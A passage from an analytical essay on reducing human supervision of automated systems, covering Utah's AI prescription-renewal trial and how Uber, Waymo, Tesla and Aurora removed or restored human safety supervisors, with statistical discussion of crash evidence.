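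Accounts agree that physicians review an initial batch of 250, but differ on what is counted. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The trade magazine Drug Topics (2026) describes the batch as the first 250 requests. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the same figure and adds that physicians will later review a random sample of about 10 per cent.

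If physicians found nothing wrong in 250 renewals of one class of drug, the rate of wrong approvals in that class would be below about 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the 250 renewals cover all drugs together, some classes might have had only a few reviews, too few to establish a limit that low for those classes.

The official text is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is still titled a draft. It confirms the three phases, which part 3C of Doctronic's attached proposal governs. Doctronic must report its results for each phase and how often physicians agreed with the system, with separate figures for approvals and refusals. The separate figures are useful because a wrong refusal usually sends the patient to a doctor,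 while a wrong approval may go unnoticed for months.

In the later phases, as these accounts describe them, the physician would go from having full authority to reviewing cases afterward, and then to reviewing only a random sample. Reviewing afterward works better here than it would for the cart, because a physician who finds a mistake can still contact the patient. But Doctronic, which would benefit from needing fewer physicians, supplies the analysis of disagreements between its system and the supervising clinicians.

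In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the trial. It objected that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who renew without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the office declined to suspend the trial. Physician review addresses the board's warning only until the first phase ends.

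The latest official account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, dates from about three months after the launch and was still online in June 2026. The trial was then in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorised every request, but the agreement doesn't give the number of reviews needed to end that phase. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. An outside team that attacked the system had found potential weaknesses. The office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

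Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The agreement runs for 12 months, until late October 2026, and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The office does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to the second phase.

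## Removing human supervisors from automated vehicles

Companies that run automated vehicles have gone further than Utah's prescription trial by removing paid human supervisors from vehicles on public roads. Here the doer is the driving software, and the checker is a person on board or in a control room who can take the wheel or stop the vehicle. Waymo, Tesla and Aurora have run vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat. Uber only reduced its supervision, but its case is the best documented because somebody died.

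### Uber's missing checkers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had one operator on board, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but two other protections were missing.

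Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each automated vehicle. An operator sat in the driver's seat while a colleague in the passenger seat noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the operator. It told investigators that this was an operational decision, which allowed it to run more cars.

The other was Volvo's own emergency braking system, which warns the driver of an imminent collision, including with pedestrians and cyclists, and brakes if the driver does nothing. This system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

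Neither reason concerned how well the software drove, although Uber had a driving record it could have examined. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if they completed the loop each time. Across all its test sites, the company had logged 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car.

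Nothing in that list indicated that the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross a road away from a crossing, the fault that mattered in Tempe. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and relied on its operators to deal with it. Their interventions kept the software's failures off the crash list, as expected of the supervised records discussed earlier.

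### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Changes its classification repeatedly as it tracks her | Could now have seen her easily on the straight road |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for a second | Still looking down |
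| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Stops suppressing, but does not brake because it can no longer avoid the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No emergency braking | Begins to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software had repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking into the car's path.

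Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. It had also limited the software's braking to 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could reach 0.92 g on that road. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the software didn't brake to make it less severe. In effect, Uber had designed the doer assuming that the checker was working. Such a doer needs redesigning before anyone removes its checker, because it deliberately leaves the hardest cases to the person.

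Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done. It varied the pedestrian's walking speed and angle in 20 ways and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 versions the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

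Volvo had an interest in the result, but independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, support it. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy and a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

### Cause and background in the Tempe report

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television programme, and looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

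The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated testing sufficiently.

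The NTSB listed the cut to one operator and the disabled Volvo system among its findings, not in that statement of cause. It found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, took away a layer of redundancy and made Uber's weak oversight more harmful. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased the risk of testing. These findings mean that Uber made a crash more likely, which is a weaker claim than that either decision caused this one.

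The evidence is also stronger for one missing checker, Volvo's system, than for the other, the second operator. Simulations and track tests suggest that Volvo's system would probably have saved the woman's life. The NTSB's case for the second operator rests only on reasoning that a colleague might have noticed the pedestrian and would have reminded the driver of her duties. A colleague who spent part of the trip looking at a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian, but it seems unlikely that the driver would have watched television for most of an hour with someone beside her.

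Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance reward.

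Her behaviour was extreme, but research that the NTSB reviewed found that people supervising machines in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring also get worse at noticing failures as those failures become rarer. Unlike the sensor-based monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested, a human checker can lose coverage because the person stops looking, even if the remaining failures are easy to see.

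Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, in December 2018. The cars initially drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept the checker, Volvo's emergency brake, active. To make the two systems compatible, Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. Before the crash, Uber had gone without the checker instead of doing this engineering work.

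### Reading a takeover record

Companies often cite takeovers, also called disengagements, as a sign of how much their software still needs a supervisor. Uber also had its operators classify takeovers on a tablet. When an operator took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds. The operator pressed "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous, and "Autonomy" if the software had only behaved oddly. This records the judgement of someone who has just seen the event, and it would help the hospital sort its cart's stops. But the judgement is only an opinion about what might have happened, and an operator should not be pressing icons in heavy traffic.

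Takeovers can make a distracted operator look alert, as the record from the night of the crash shows. A little over 19 minutes before impact, the operator's television programme was already playing when the software warned her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, marked the event on the tablet and switched the software back on after another ten seconds.

The operator responded well when the software alerted her, but in the crash it didn't alert her. How quickly a supervisor answers alerts is therefore poor evidence that they will catch failures the doer doesn't detect. The log also omits any time the operator should have acted and didn't, unless a collision follows. If supervisors become less attentive, they take over less often, and the software seems to have improved.

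Takeover rates are also hard to compare between companies because each company decides when its supervisors should step in. One may tell them to take over at the first sign of awkward driving, while another may tell them to wait. Fu and colleagues tried to sort the California reports and found that companies' descriptions don't always resolve this. A falling takeover rate supports removing supervisors only if the company also shows that its instructions, routes and supervisors' attention stayed the same.

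### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of the four. The early data from Schwall and colleagues included only 65,000 driverless miles. By December 2025, Waymo reported 170.7 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver, across four metropolitan areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which takes these figures from the company's disclosures, adds that the total reached 200 million in February 2026. Both totals are well above CleanTechnica's rough figure of 100 million.

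Waymo's driverless operations still involve people. Remote staff can advise the software, and Waymo starts with people at the wheel in new places, where its record in a city such as Phoenix does not establish whether a driver is needed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites an April 2025 Reuters report that Waymo would begin collecting data in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides.

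The main public evidence about the driverless cars compares their crashes or insurance claims with those of human drivers.

| Miles without a driver | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% lower |
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | 55% lower |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% lower |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% lower |

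The crash figures come from Kusano and colleagues (2024), and the insurance figures from a series of studies begun by Di Lillo and colleagues. The insurance comparison has an advantage because claims arise in much the same way for both groups. The insurance researchers also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, and the reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 per cent.

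The latest peer-reviewed crash comparison (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and separates crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes also fell by a statistically significant amount.

A percentage reduction based on few crashes can look more precise than it is, and more miles of driving reduce the uncertainty. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 injury crashes over some distance and the driverless cars had four. The reduction is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 49 to 95 per cent. Over ten times the distance, with 200 expected crashes and 40 actual ones, the reduction is still 80 per cent, but the interval narrows to between 73 and 86 per cent. Dividing the crashes into eleven types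 widens the intervals again, so the figure for a rare type is much less certain than the figure for all crashes.

Deaths are rarer still, and even 200 million miles is short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Human drivers often don't report small collisions, while a company running driverless cars has to report them to the federal regulator. The researchers therefore corrected the human crash figures for unreported crashes, as well as for types of vehicle and road. A critic could object that the comparisons depend partly on these corrections and that Kusano and the co-authors are Waymo researchers. Differences in reporting have less effect on the figures for serious injuries and insurance claims, so the larger reductions in those outcomes are reassuring.

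*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the share of each crash type between human drivers and automated vehicles, which does not require knowing how far each group drove. Suppose 40 of every 100 human crashes occur at intersections. If automation prevents 90 per cent of those and half of the others, 4 intersection crashes and 30 others remain. The share at intersections falls from 40 to 12 per cent. The share of other types rises from 60 to 88 per cent, even though their number has halved. Shares can therefore show where the software is relatively strong or weak, but not whether the cars crash less often overall.

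None of these studies measures the effect of removing Waymo's supervisors. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, the automated car with a supervisor causes 10, and the same car without one causes 20. The driverless car has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but removing the supervisor has doubled its crashes. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis may care most about the comparison with human drivers, while a company deciding whether to keep its supervisors also needs to know the effect of removing them.

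### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars and a human observer in the front seat of each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). Within days, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was looking into cars that appeared to have broken traffic laws.

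The monitor usually sat in the passenger seat, ready to intervene. Between July and November 2025, Tesla reported nine crashes to NHTSA over roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or about one every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes.

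Nine crashes suggest a problem but are too few to measure the crash rate precisely. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 29,000 miles to one in 122,000. Every rate in that range is higher than the human figure of one in 200,000, but the two counts don't cover quite the same events. Tesla's nine include a collision with an animal and contact with a stationary object in a parking lot, which many human drivers would never report.

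These cars also had monitors, so the nine crashes are only those the monitors failed to prevent. The federal reports don't cover interventions, so the public cannot estimate how the software would have performed without them.

At first, Tesla asked the regulator to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders couldn't tell what had happened in most of these crashes. Fuller descriptions appeared in 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took control, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor behind the wheel and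 no passengers.

Tesla's remote staff can drive the car, whereas those at other services usually only advise the software. A checker with more authority can rescue the car from more situations but also cause more crashes. The two crashes described above count towards *f* in the earlier formula, the mishaps that the checker causes. They also show that two supervisors do not necessarily give a car twice the protection of one. Once the remote operator had control, the monitor at the wheel would have had to recognise a colleague's mistake and override it within a second or two.

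Tesla later submitted four more reports, one of which is formally classified as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, puts the number of reported crashes involving remote operators at five by November 2026. It also finds that robotaxi crashes had increased faster than miles driven.

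Tesla gives a much more favourable picture of Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software it sells to car owners, claiming that it has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead disputes Tesla's methods and points to growing numbers of crashes in which airbags deployed. Both sides are using the wrong measure for deciding whether to remove supervisors, because their figures cover the software together with its human checker, an owner who sits at the wheel and is responsible for taking over. The mix of trips is also changing, with city driving rising from 36 to 42 per cent of the miles in a year.

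Jacobs reported after the end of 2025 that every Austin robotaxi still carried a monitor. By early September 2026, Tesla was carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Tesla can easily put a monitor back in a Model Y, but restoring a safety driver to a Cybercab service would mean using a different vehicle, because a person on board might be able to stop the Cybercab but could not steer it.

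### Aurora's returning observer

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with two driverless trucks built by PACCAR. Within weeks, PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because of certain prototype parts in the trucks. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced the change on 16 May in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025). He agreed to the request but insisted that the trucks could operate safely without a person in the driver's seat.

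Aurora based that view on its safety case, which it supported with 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025). Truck Driver News' *Aurora Innovation makes change to the driverless operations* reports that Aurora's trucks had by then driven just over 6,000 miles without a driver. That is too few miles to learn almost anything about crashes, so Aurora had to base its decision to go driverless on the tests and the safety case.

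A person had remained in the cab even before PACCAR's request, with observers riding in the back, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Aurora said the observer in the front seat would not operate the truck either, and would only monitor the trip and help if the truck broke down. An Aurora spokesperson said observers could sit in any seat because "they do not interact with the truck" when it drives itself.

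If that is right, the arrangement is closer to shadow operation with a person in place of a sensor, and the observer is not a checker. PACCAR's request makes more sense if it wanted someone who could reach the controls when a prototype part failed. PACCAR declined to comment and Urmson did not explain which parts he meant, so outsiders can't tell which description of the observer's job is accurate.

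Aurora removed the observer in July 2026, but only from its second-generation trucks, which use new hardware and a different vehicle, made by International. Aurora completed a new safety case for these trucks before the launch. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that Edge Case, an outside firm, reviewed the safety case and called it well structured. A member of Aurora's roadside assistance team may still ride in the back on some trips, though Aurora says this person is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving".

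Aurora's trucks had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, less than half the million miles that a single new truck is supposed to last. Even if the fleet had no crashes in that distance, the true crash rate could be as high as one in about 147,000 miles. Those miles are also only indirect evidence about the new truck with an empty cab, because they were driven by older trucks with observers on board.

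The truck makers were more cautious than Aurora. PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley analyst cited in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. The analyst called the empty cab "the final significant milestone" for showing that the technology was ready for commercial use, so Aurora had a financial reason to remove the observer beyond saving wages. The truck makers also want the business to succeed, but a crash could damage their reputations, and PACCAR had a person put back in the driver's seat within weeks of the launch.

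### Exposure, openness and reversibility

| | Operation before the change | What outsiders can examine | How the person can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, second operator | Part of about 50,000 trips on the test route | A full official investigation, after a death | Uber restored two operators after nine months |
| Waymo, safety driver | 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019 | Replayed takeovers, crash comparisons and insurance claims | Waymo still starts with drivers in some new places |
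| Tesla, onboard monitor | About 500,000 miles with monitors by November 2025 | Crash reports, without descriptions until 2026 | Easily in a Model Y, but not as a driver in a Cybercab |
| Aurora, observer | Nearly 440,000 driverless miles, mostly on an older type of truck | Reports on the safety case and the result of an outside review | Aurora moved the observer to the front seat within weeks |

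The distances are not directly comparable, because a mile on a motorway at night presents different hazards from a mile in a city centre, and Uber's 50,000 trips repeated the same few streets. Even so, Waymo's exposure is far greater than the other three companies', and it is the only one of the four to have published an estimate of the crashes its supervisors prevented.

Companies differ in what they disclose as well as how much. Waymo's studies report outcomes, which an insurer or academic can check against other data. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the company's reasons for expecting safety, including how it decides on releases, which safety performance indicators it uses and what its command centre does. A company can offer only reasons before it has driven far, and it needs outcomes to confirm them later. Tesla's crash reports give outcomes without much explanation,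 and for a long time they didn't include a description of each crash.

In all four cases, the company that would benefit from needing fewer people made the decision. Regulators controlled permits in some states, but no outside body required a company to bring its rate of justified interventions below a set maximum first. PACCAR, acting as a supplier, provided the most effective outside check on timing.

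### The comparison nobody has published

No company appears to have published a controlled comparison of the same vehicle with and without its supervisor. The early Waymo data come closest, but they include too few driverless miles to show the effect of removing the operator. With operators on board, the cars had 19 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 3 per million. Without them, the cars had one contact in 65,000 miles, or about 15 per million. Because that rate rests on a single event, the true driverless rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 86 per million, so removing the operators might have made the cars much safer or nearly thirty times more dangerous.

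Waymo used a model in its replay to fill that gap, and estimated 46 contacts without operators, or 7.5 per million miles. This is the best published figure for what human checkers contribute, but it applies to software from 2019.

Academics outside the companies have also compared supervised and driverless cars. Chen and Shladover (2024) examined crash rates in San Francisco for four groups: human-driven Uber rides, supervised automated vehicles, driverless Waymo cars and driverless cars from Cruise, a competitor. The groups share a city but may differ in company, software, streets and time of day. Companies tend to remove the driver after the software has improved, and to start in easier conditions such as emptier streets. Both practices make driverless cars look better than they would in a fair comparison.

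Aurora has one fleet with observers and one without, but comparing them wouldn't isolate the observers' effect because the fleets also use different trucks and hardware. If the observers really never intervene, their absence shouldn't affect the driving at all.

A company could settle the question by randomly assigning supervisors to half of its cars on each shift, keeping the software, area and hours the same for both halves, and counting contacts. If the true rates were 3.1 and 7.5 contacts per million miles, as in Waymo's replay, each half would have to drive about 4.3 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For an outcome ten times rarer, such as an injury, each half would have to drive about 43 million miles.

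Aurora's total driverless mileage is a tenth of the smaller distance. For Waymo, the driverless half of the trial would be a small part of the 170.7 million miles it had driven by the end of 2025. The main expense would be paying supervisors for the other 4.3 million miles, which at an average of 20 mph is about 215,000 hours of work, or roughly 6 million dollars at 30 dollars an hour. The best time to run such a trial is just before the company removes its supervisors, when it is already paying them and already has evidence that the car is safe enough to drive alone.
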